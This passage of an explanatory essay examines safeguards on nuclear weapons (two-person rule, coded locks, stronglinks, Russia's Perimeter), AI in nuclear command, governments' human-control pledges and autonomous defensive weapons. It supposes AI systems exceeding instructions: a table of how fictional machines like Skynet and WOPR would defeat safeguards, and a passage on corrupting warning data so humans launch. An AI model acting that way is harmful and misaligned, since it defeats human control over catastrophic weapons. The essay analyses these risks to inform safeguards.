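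The president's card shows the same tension. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes containing his card, and the FBI later found it in the rubbish. The loss mainly threatened positive control, because Reagan could not have identified himself in the usual way. Anyone who found the card would still have had to reach the command centre and pass for the president.

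### Two people, a code and a real flight

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together at every step that could arm or launch a weapon. Split knowledge supports this rule by ensuring that no one person knows enough to complete the procedure. The armed forces also screen and monitor the people who do this work.

The two-person rule protects well against one person who is mad, disloyal or mistaken. It protects much less against a shared error, since both officers see the same message and have had the same training. In *Fail-Safe*, a second officer beside Colonel Grady would not have helped much if he too had expected forged recall orders. The rule is a serious obstacle for a machine, though, because a program can't turn metal keys. It would have to deceive at least four officers or find an electrical route around the keys.

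A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force describes PALs as mechanical systems that block arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied forces physically held some of them. Later versions limit the number of wrong guesses.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that PALs have limits. Its *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. They may only delay a thief with a workshop and plenty of time, who may eventually take the weapon apart. A PAL is also useless against anyone who has the code, so its value depends on where the code is kept and how many people can get at it.

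Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the Minuteman missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros. By his account, commanders feared that a real code might delay a wartime launch, and the crews' checklist included making sure that every digit was set to zero. He said proper codes replaced the zeros in 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman.

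No public document settles the matter. Blair had worked with the equipment he described, so his account carries a lot of weight, but an official denial to Congress carries some too. Even if he was right, launch procedure still required a genuine order and two people to turn the keys. The zeros would have removed the safeguard against crews who conspired to launch without an order. The motive he describes is believable, because a commander whose job is to guarantee that weapons work has reason to dislike a lock that could stop them from being launched.

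The last group of safeguards is inside the warhead. A nuclear explosion requires the explosives around the core to go off at almost exactly the same moment, so a fire or stray spark is far more likely to wreck the bomb than to produce a nuclear blast. Crawford (2023) gives an early example of an additional safeguard, a sensor in the second version of the W-25 warhead that let it fire only after conditions that matched its intended use.

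Modern warheads rely on **stronglinks**, tough switches that keep electrical energy away from the detonators. Sandia National Laboratories invented them in the 1960s, and its newspaper, Sandia Lab News (2013), explains that they follow the "always/never" rule, under which a weapon must always work when its use is authorised and never detonate otherwise. Typically, one stronglink closes only when it receives a unique signal that a person intends to use the weapon, and another closes only when it senses the acceleration of a real flight. An experimental design described in an undated Sandia Lab News article used light instead of electricity. The light bounced around a closed chamber until a sensor detected the right acceleration, then a small mirror turned and directed it to a cell that powered the firing system.

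Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, writes that such passive features let designers claim safety at levels like one in a million or one in a billion without underground nuclear tests. Designers get these numbers by reasoning about components, since nobody can stage a billion accidents. The numbers are plausible for a lightning strike or a dropped bomb, but they do not apply to an unauthorised launch, because a missile launched on a machine's command accelerates exactly like one the president ordered.

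### British, Russian and Chinese practice

British submarines carry "letters of last resort", in which each new prime minister tells the captains what to do if an attack has cut them off from any surviving authority. Hays finds no public evidence of similar letters on American submarines. Britain's missiles have no permissive action links (PALs) that need a code from outside the vessel, so a captain and enough of his officers could physically launch them without the government's involvement. Britain relies instead on its crews' discipline and on procedures that need several people.

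*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American and Russian systems as vast, decades-old networks, each under a single decision-maker. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, and outside experts disagree about whether the president needs the consent of one of the other two. Russian commanders have also long had equipment for launching missiles from central command posts without the crews nearest the silos. This allows them to launch if those crews are dead, but it also bypasses people who might refuse the order.

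Saltini and colleagues note that China has a simpler and newer system, under the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. For decades China kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. This is a crude but very good safeguard, since no software can fire a warhead that is in storage. The safeguard is weakening, as China has built hundreds of new silos and is developing early-warning satellites, and the Pentagon believes it wants to be able to launch before an enemy's missiles land.

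### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building the doomsday machine of *Dr. Strangelove*. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles based near Soviet territory, or on submarines, could destroy Moscow before anyone there ordered retaliation. Engineers proposed a system that would launch the surviving missiles with no human involvement. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders rejected this and adopted a version that kept people involved, called Perimeter. It was tested successfully in November 1984 and went into service in 1985.

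Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, describe it in much the same way:

1. Perimeter is normally dormant. In a crisis, senior leaders switch it on, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If there have been explosions, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it assumes that somebody entitled to give orders is alive, and it waits.
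4. If the links are dead, authority passes to a small crew on duty in a deep bunker.
5. The crew launches command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the missile force as they fly across the country.

Klare describes the later steps similarly: the system alerts officers, who may retaliate without further instruction. Leaders thus delegate authority to the crew. They choose the conditions and switch Perimeter on, and the crew takes the final step. The popular image of a computer that fires everything by itself is therefore wrong, at least for the system as built.

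It is harder to judge how much protection the crew provides. They could refuse to launch, and Yarynich regarded them as a real safeguard. But they would be underground without contact with Moscow, and almost everything they knew about the war would come from Perimeter. They would have no independent way to learn that the links had failed for some reason other than an attack, so they could easily end up just approving what the system indicated.

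A false alarm from a warning satellite, like the one in 1983, would not meet these conditions, because Perimeter requires actual explosions. Yarynich argued that this made the Soviet Union safer. A leader who saw a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that a real attack would be answered, instead of launching at once. This argument holds only if leaders would trust the system enough to wait, and if nothing except an all-out attack could produce both explosions and silence. An accidental nuclear explosion during a crisis might produce both if it also cut communications.

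Perimeter's present state is uncertain. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it still existed and was on duty. According to Russian media accounts cited by Klare, it uses some form of AI. That could mean anything from new software for sorting sensor data to a system that decides whether to launch. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with President Trump. All these statements come from people with a reason to make the system sound formidable. No outsider has confirmed whether the bunker still has a crew, whether Perimeter now stays switched on, or which missiles would launch on its command.

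### Why a government might want automatic retaliation

An enemy that believes it can kill the leaders before they order retaliation may be tempted to try. Governments have looked for ways to reduce this risk since the 1950s, when President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. An automatic system also allows retaliation when the leaders cannot order it, without depending on a commander who might die or lose his nerve.

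In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, warned of "attack-time compression". New missiles that fly very fast or avoid detection might reach the United States before the president could receive a warning and choose a reply. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the country might need an AI-based system, with "predetermined response decisions", that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" quickly enough.

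Like Perimeter, this would be delegated authority, but it would be more dangerous. Perimeter acts only after warheads have exploded and the leaders have stopped communicating. A system meant to respond before an attack lands would have to rely on sensors that have been wrong before.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was generally enthusiastic about military AI, read the article and answered, "No. We do not." Klare objects that a machine would lack the doubts of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Engineers could program a system to distrust a surprising report, which partly answers Klare, but they couldn't find out how much distrust is right because, as Wiener saw, there is no experience of nuclear war to learn from. Klare also points out that an adversary could hack such a system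 or deceive its sensors.

The United States doesn't need to answer a first strike within minutes, because it has missile submarines. But the link between a living president and those submarines might not survive the strike. The government already spends heavily on this problem. It keeps airborne command posts that can take over from the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and relay aircraft that can pass orders to submarines and launch the Minuteman missiles. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) between 2025 and 2034. Making people and radios harder to destroy addresses Lowther and McGiffin's worry without removing the human decision.

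A defender of automatic retaliation has to prove that the system would almost never launch by mistake. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 and that an automatic system would halve it by convincing the enemy that a reply is certain. If a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. Both starting numbers are guesses, and no test could establish that mistaken launches would be that rare.

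A government might also want an automatic system to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It becomes easier to believe if the leader has given up the power to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. The scenario involved a Russian invasion of Estonia, and the researchers varied the kind of accompanying nuclear threat. As they expected, the results supported the view that an automated threat can be more credible than a vague one, or than an explicit threat that leaves people in control. They regard such threats as extremely dangerous,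 so the finding is a warning about what might tempt a leader.

A survey can't show what a prime minister would do in a real crisis with contradictory intelligence reports. Respondents are also told that the system is automatic, but a real adversary couldn't be sure of this, because a government could claim to have given up control and secretly keep it. And if both sides do give up control, neither can back down to avoid war. Still, the experiment identifies a motive mostly missing from fiction, where presidents hand over the weapons because they trust the machine. A real leader might do so to make an opponent fear it.

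### The fictional machines against the real safeguards

Colossus, WOPR, Skynet and the doomsday machine would encounter these safeguards at different points. In the table, "Skynet" refers to the version in the first Terminator film.

| Safeguard | Colossus | WOPR | Skynet | Doomsday machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh order from the president | Would block it, but he gave this up | Would block its own launch attempt | Would block it, but the military gave this up | Would block it, but the leaders gave this up |
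| Two-person crews | Would block it | Would block it, but the government removed them | Would block it if crews remained | Has none |
| Coded locks | No help, as it holds full control | Would block it if guesses were limited | No help if it had the codes | No help |
| Flight sensors in the warhead | Would stop explosions in silos, not missiles in flight | No help | No help | Impossible, as its bombs never fly |
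| Independent sensors | No help, as it knows there is no attack | Would expose its simulated attack | No help | No help, as the explosion is real |

Colossus has been given full control of the weapons, so codes and authentication would not stop it. Crews with physical keys would have stopped it from firing on the Soviet oil field, because they would have required an order from the president. In the novel, flight sensors would have prevented the explosion in the silo but not the attack on Los Angeles.

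**WOPR** is the machine that real safeguards would handle best, and the film's plot works only because it removes one safeguard and weakens another. If officers had still been in the silos, WOPR could not have launched anything even with the codes. A lock that shut down after a few wrong guesses would also have stopped it. The film invents the automatic launch if WOPR goes silent, which resembles a version of Perimeter with fewer checks that treats silence alone as proof of an attack.

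Whether **Skynet** could launch missiles in the 1984 film depends on what the military had connected to it. If officers still had to turn keys, Skynet could not have launched them on its own. The version in *Terminator 3* would also need a route from the networks it infects to the missiles. Knight-Boyle writes that the older American command equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet, and that modernisation will make the new equipment more exposed. Skynet's plan in the 1991 sequel shows a limit of all these measures, which is that American locks cannot affect Russia's reply once American missiles are flying towards it.

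The film's doomsday machine goes off as designed, so devices against unauthorised use would not have stopped it. Perimeter is the better comparison. In the film, the machine is triggered when one bomb explodes on Soviet soil, even though the premier is alive and on the telephone to Washington. Perimeter, as Hoffman and Yarynich describe it, would not have launched in that situation, because its links to the leadership were still working. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, as it did the film's machine, so neither could deter anyone.

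A machine without command access would have an easier route. It could corrupt the warning data, as WOPR does by accident, and cause people to launch the weapons themselves. If the president believed the attack was real and ordered a launch, he would identify himself correctly, the message would carry valid codes, the crews would turn their keys, and the warheads' sensors would detect a genuine flight. The two-person rule, the PALs and the stronglinks would therefore not stop the attack. Somebody would have to notice that the radar and satellite data didn't match, or telephone a base that was supposed to have been destroyed, as the officers do in *WarGames*.

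## AI in nuclear command today, and the promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have said much less publicly about how far software already shapes the information that person will have.

### What is in use and what is only planned

Specialists disagree about whether there is any AI in NC3. Shanahan, the retired general who had rejected the idea of automated retaliation, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 took it as settled that AI was already in some parts of NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear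 Risks* (2026).

They probably draw the boundary of NC3 in different places. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed them. One analyst might count a program that sorts satellite images for all the armed forces as part of NC3, while another might leave it out. The Federation's report doesn't name any particular system in service, so it is weak evidence of how far the process has gone. But Shanahan's claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with what serving officers were saying publicly. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman, who plans for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a conference that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Shanahan's claim holds only if "directly" means something like software that could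 issue a launch order.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that some nuclear work continues, for example on using AI to defend NC3 against cyberattack.

**Early-warning systems** have long been automated, but their use of machine learning is new. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a more ambitious tool that would combine radar, satellite images, video and secret intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score. The unit wanted the tool to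 display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Pentagon requested a tool that should work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in automated workflows. The request covered space and missile threats in general and did not describe the tool as part of NC3. But the tool would watch for some of the same launches as NC3 does, and a commander in a nuclear crisis would surely want to know what it had found.

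AI is best established in **intelligence analysis**, mostly outside the nuclear forces. The Pentagon used it to support analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. Conclusions drawn with such tools can end up in a nuclear briefing without being labelled as AI-assisted, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (which produces text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options.

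The plans for **decision support** are fairly specific. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex, urgent situations. Cotton said that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He added that STRATCOM had no WOPR and never would. The output of such a tool is only advisory, but it could determine which options a president sees.

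Neuman hoped that AI in **communications** would choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order when an enemy had compromised some routes. This would place software between the president and the crews, closer to command access than any other use. The software could lose or delay a genuine order. It couldn't forge an order unless it had the codes that prove an order is real, so engineers would need to keep those codes out of its reach.

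Maintenance is the least worrying use of AI in nuclear command. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described tools that would use past faults to predict new ones and plan upgrades. A bad prediction might take a radar out of service at the wrong moment, but people would have time to notice.

| Function | In use | Planned or in development | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Semi-automated detection and tracking | Machine learning to remove false tracks and combine data | Alerts that trigger a response with no human check |
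| Intelligence analysis | AI in conventional operations | Wider use, including AI agents | Continuous tracking of hidden submarines |
| Decision support | No confirmed nuclear use | Faster preparation of options | Advice on whether to retaliate |
| Communications | No confirmed use of AI | Choosing routes for orders | Agents that rebuild the network without asking |
| Maintenance and cyber defence | Some AI in cyber defence | Prediction of faults | Equipment that repairs itself |

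Nearly all of this evidence is American. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems, but outsiders can't check how far this has gone. The claims about AI in Russia's Perimeter system are also unconfirmed.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions, and Britain's defence AI strategy committed the country to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

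"Informing" is the important word in the joint paper. Taken seriously, it would mean keeping people involved in warning and analysis as well as launch. But Shanahan points out that the three governments didn't mention AI in the paper. He also notes that the State Department put similar language into a draft of its declaration on military AI, then removed every reference to nuclear weapons before publishing it.

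Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary was similar. The two countries had never before addressed nuclear weapons and AI together, and the promise brought China into a group that had consisted of three Western allies. On the face of it, though, a president who approves whatever a program recommends has still kept control over the decision.

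A month later Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. In section 1638, Congress made it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This is the only one of these commitments in national law, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it mainly covers what happens after a president has decided.

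In resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025, the UN General Assembly warned of the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control. Well over a hundred states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and more than 40 abstained. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is a non-binding recommendation.

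Israel and North Korea appear to be the only nuclear-armed states that have made no such statement. Making one would be awkward for Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Russian, Indian and Pakistani officials have endorsed human control in more general terms, but none of the three countries joined the statements of 2022 or 2024. Russia's absence matters most, because *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) names it as a country that might automate a launch.

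### The declarations of autumn 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government's account of the meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The name comes from an executive order that month, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*). Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

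On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Press reports described it as a promise of talks on nuclear risk without specific commitments, and the text supports that description. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the declaration's four points in full. Three concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

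The declaration has no timetable and does not mention AI or human control. Washington, Moscow and Beijing each published a version, but Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that they differed mainly in the order of the countries, so the other versions are unlikely to contain a promise about AI. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could take up AI later, but for now Russia has agreed to less on this subject than China has.

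| Commitment | Covers the decision to launch | Covers the information behind it | Mentions AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate sentence | Political promise |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Mainly its execution | Only the checking of messages | Yes | US law, with no penalty |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Recommendation |
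| Trump, Xi and Putin, 2026 | No | No | No | Political promise |

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

A human who really decides is a strong safeguard against some of the dangers. The promise rules out the kind of delegated authority that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. If governments build their equipment to match it, a machine that exceeds its instructions would still need a person to complete the launch. Few critics want governments to drop the promise. A team at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which describes the human in the loop as possibly "necessary but insufficient".

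Someone can keep the formal power to decide but have almost no means of making a real decision. One reason is automation bias, which Shanahan expects to be worst when people are under extreme stress, short of time and unsure what is happening. A missile warning produces all of those conditions. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out the opposite risk, that operators who distrust a system completely may hesitate when it is right.

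Officers who have spent years checking a program's conclusions may lose the ability to reach their own. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems written for the British government, recommends that personnel keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without it.

Having less time to decide makes all this worse. If software gives a high-confidence answer in two seconds, the officers who judge whether an attack is real may feel there is less to discuss. One panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and others time to talk, though the organisations that buy military AI generally treat delay as a defect.

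Upstream errors are harder to guard against because they can defeat the comparison between sensors that the warning system depends on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack during a particular crisis is 1 in 10,000. Each of two sensors detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false report 1 time in 1,000 when there is no attack. If one sensor reports an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 9%, because false reports are much more common than attacks. If both report one and they fail independently, the chance rises to about 99%.

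Now suppose that the same AI program processes the data from both sensors, and that all the false reports come from a flaw in that program, so they always appear in both. The second report then adds no information, and the chance of a real attack is still about 9%. The president is told that two independent systems agree, and reasonably believes the chance is 99%. Even though he is in the loop and paying attention, he may start a war because of an error in a program he has never heard of.

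Neuman argued that a human had to be in the loop because, if someone corrupted the data, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was right. But a human who sees only the same data could not tell either, and would need information that didn't come through the system.

The promises are also weaker than they sound. The officers at Neuman's conference were firm that only the president would decide to use a nuclear weapon, but for the rest of NC3 they wanted humans in the loop "or at least on" it. Having a human only "on" the loop might be sensible for scheduling repairs, but in early warning it could mean that a person watches a machine reach a conclusion and has seconds to object.

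Conventional war offers some evidence of what happens when people don't check the intelligence behind an assessment. Agahi cites the war against Iran, in which AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed to choose targets, and the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike is a grim warning about speed and bad intelligence, but it isn't evidence that a machine acted without authorisation. An air campaign with a long list of targets also differs in many ways from a single decision about a nuclear attack.

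### The case that AI could buy time

Keeping AI out of nuclear command isn't obviously the safe choice, because human judgement and older software have a poor record of false alarms. Agahi describes several ways AI might help. A program could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings and warn operators that the sensor is faulty, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several false alarms. The specialists Shaw and colleagues interviewed also named greater confidence in warnings as one of the main opportunities AI offers.

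In the invented example, a program that removed nine out of ten false reports without missing more attacks would raise the chance that a single report was real from about 9% to about 50%. That is a big improvement, but the president would still be deciding on a report that was as likely to be false as real. If software also cut four minutes from the assessment, the president could have four more minutes to think.

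He might not get those minutes, because an enemy with the same technology could attack faster. Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions (Eurasia Review, *USSTRATCOM Commander*, 2026). Shanahan fears that AI might one day find submarines and mobile missiles reliably. A country that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would feel more pressure to fire them early, even if it had a good warning system.

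Better detection also has limits. A program may recognise a missile launch very well and still be unable to determine whether it is a test, an accident or the start of a war, because that depends on politics as much as on physics.

The safest use of AI in nuclear early warning is probably to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. A program that can only lower confidence in a warning may cause people to miss a real attack, but it can't make them more likely to believe a false alarm. That trade-off suits a country with missile submarines, which could still retaliate after a first strike, much better than one that could lose all its weapons.

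### Turning the promise into safeguards

A November 2026 feature in the Arms Control Association's journal argues that governments must turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards. People have suggested several ways to do this.

A **fail-safe review** is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another at the end of 2021. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed state needs a new review that takes account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed, that engineers can test it adequately and that human judgement is central, but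 AI puts all three assumptions in doubt.

A review like this could establish where AI already affects the information a leader relies on, which the promises leave unanswered. Its reviewers would need access to secrets and enough independence to report bad news, and it is hard to have both. Each country would also be reviewing itself, so its rivals would have to take the results on trust.

Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a limit for the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, for instance 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mixture of people and software they use. They borrow the method from civil nuclear power, where American regulators decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Analysts would list the errors that could begin an accident, estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to catch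 them, and multiply these probabilities.

In this hypothetical example, false threat data appears in a system once every ten years, and three safeguards could stop it from causing a launch: other automatic systems, human operators and the leader. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Every check is independent | Operators defer to the software | The leader defers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
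| Chance of false data in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Other systems miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Accidental launch in a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

All three arrangements have a human in the loop, yet the risk in the last is 2,500 times the risk in the first. This is the best argument for the method, because it makes people look at how well humans check rather than whether one is present. The method's main weakness is that the result depends almost entirely on how often frightened people defer to a machine, which nobody can measure for a real nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failings badly. They think it would be worth trying even if it failed, because governments would learn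 that they can't show their systems to be safe.

Even with a single limit for the whole system, each function would need separate attention. Participants at the Federation's roundtable judged the risks to be lower for research and extreme for decision support. The Federation therefore suggests starting with bounded tasks such as maintenance, logistics and the search for software flaws. It also wants "firebreaks", so that a tool adopted for one job can't move into a more dangerous one without new tests and new permission. A program used to sort images, for example, would have to pass a review before it could rank threats. Testers should examine the people and the software together, since a good program can make a careless team worse.

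The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations for the two countries by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems, a military hotline, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, both governments could use the same words for very different degrees of automation.

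One worry is that an AI system with no access to any missile could malfunction or exceed its instructions and interfere with a rival's nuclear command network. The targeted country might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered an attack, and it could reasonably fear that someone was trying to blind it before a first strike. A hotline would help only if the system's owners had noticed what it was doing and could convince the other side that they hadn't intended it.

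## Where machines already act without a fresh order

For decades, ships' guns have fired at incoming missiles and circuit breakers have cut off faulty power lines without a human decision at the time. Governments have promised such a decision before any nuclear launch, but nobody promises one in these cases. The machines act on authority that people delegated earlier, when they chose the settings, so a machine that acts on a bad setting is still following its instructions.

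### Weapons that can fire by themselves

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since about 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at targets without an order from the crew. One radar searches for objects, and a computer works out from each object's speed and course whether it could hit the ship. If it could, a second radar tracks it and the gun opens fire, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute in later versions. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can correct the gun's aim. The crew can also choose a manual mode, in which the system finds and tracks the target but a sailor gives the order to fire.

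Suppose a missile skims the waves at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound. A ship's radar might first see it about 25 kilometres away, when it comes over the horizon, which leaves 83 seconds before impact. A missile three times as fast leaves 28 seconds. The Phalanx gun can hit either missile only in roughly the last kilometre and a half, which the slower one covers in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. A sailor might have time to approve one shot, but not several at missiles arriving together from different directions.

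Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls longer-range missiles and gives the crew more choices. Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018).

| Mode | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Chooses the target and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Recommends targets, using rules the crew has entered | Decides and fires |
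| Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps before launch | Must still act before a missile can leave |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets the rules | Can stop it |

Only Auto-Special lets Aegis fire without a fresh order, although the name "Auto SM" suggests that mode does too. The rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, work like conditional instructions. Under one such statement, Aegis might engage any object that approaches from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed, unless it identifies itself as friendly. Officers write and test these statements in advance. No missile can leave the ship until someone turns a physical key. The key permits firing for as long as it stays turned, whereas a nuclear launch crew turns its keys to carry out one order.

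The Patriot, a land-based missile system, can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever its rules classify as a threat unless an operator stops it. Crews have generally used automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to react and don't look much like friendly aircraft. The classification can be wrong, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied planes.

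Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the 1990s, searches for targets, while these three systems only respond to something flying at them. The Harpy circles over an area for hours and dives on an enemy radar when it switches on. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular radar, and may not know who is near that radar.

Armies are also experimenting with automation across whole forces. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes an American test in Arizona in August 2020. Sensors tracked a simulated enemy and sent the data to a base in Washington state, where computers using AI processed it and sent firing instructions back to artillery in Arizona. The sequence reportedly took 20 seconds, which shows how little time an officer might have to check the target. The article treats such projects as building blocks for something like Skynet, but an exercise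 with a simulated enemy is weak evidence for that.

### What American policy allows

The Pentagon has governed autonomy in weapons since 2012 through Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when it was revised in January 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

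The directive requires developers to test the weapons thoroughly, and people must be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A weapon has to keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. However, supervised systems are exempt from these reviews if they defend ships or bases with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for the crew to handle. The exemption covers the best-known autonomous weapons in American service, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, in their normal defensive roles.

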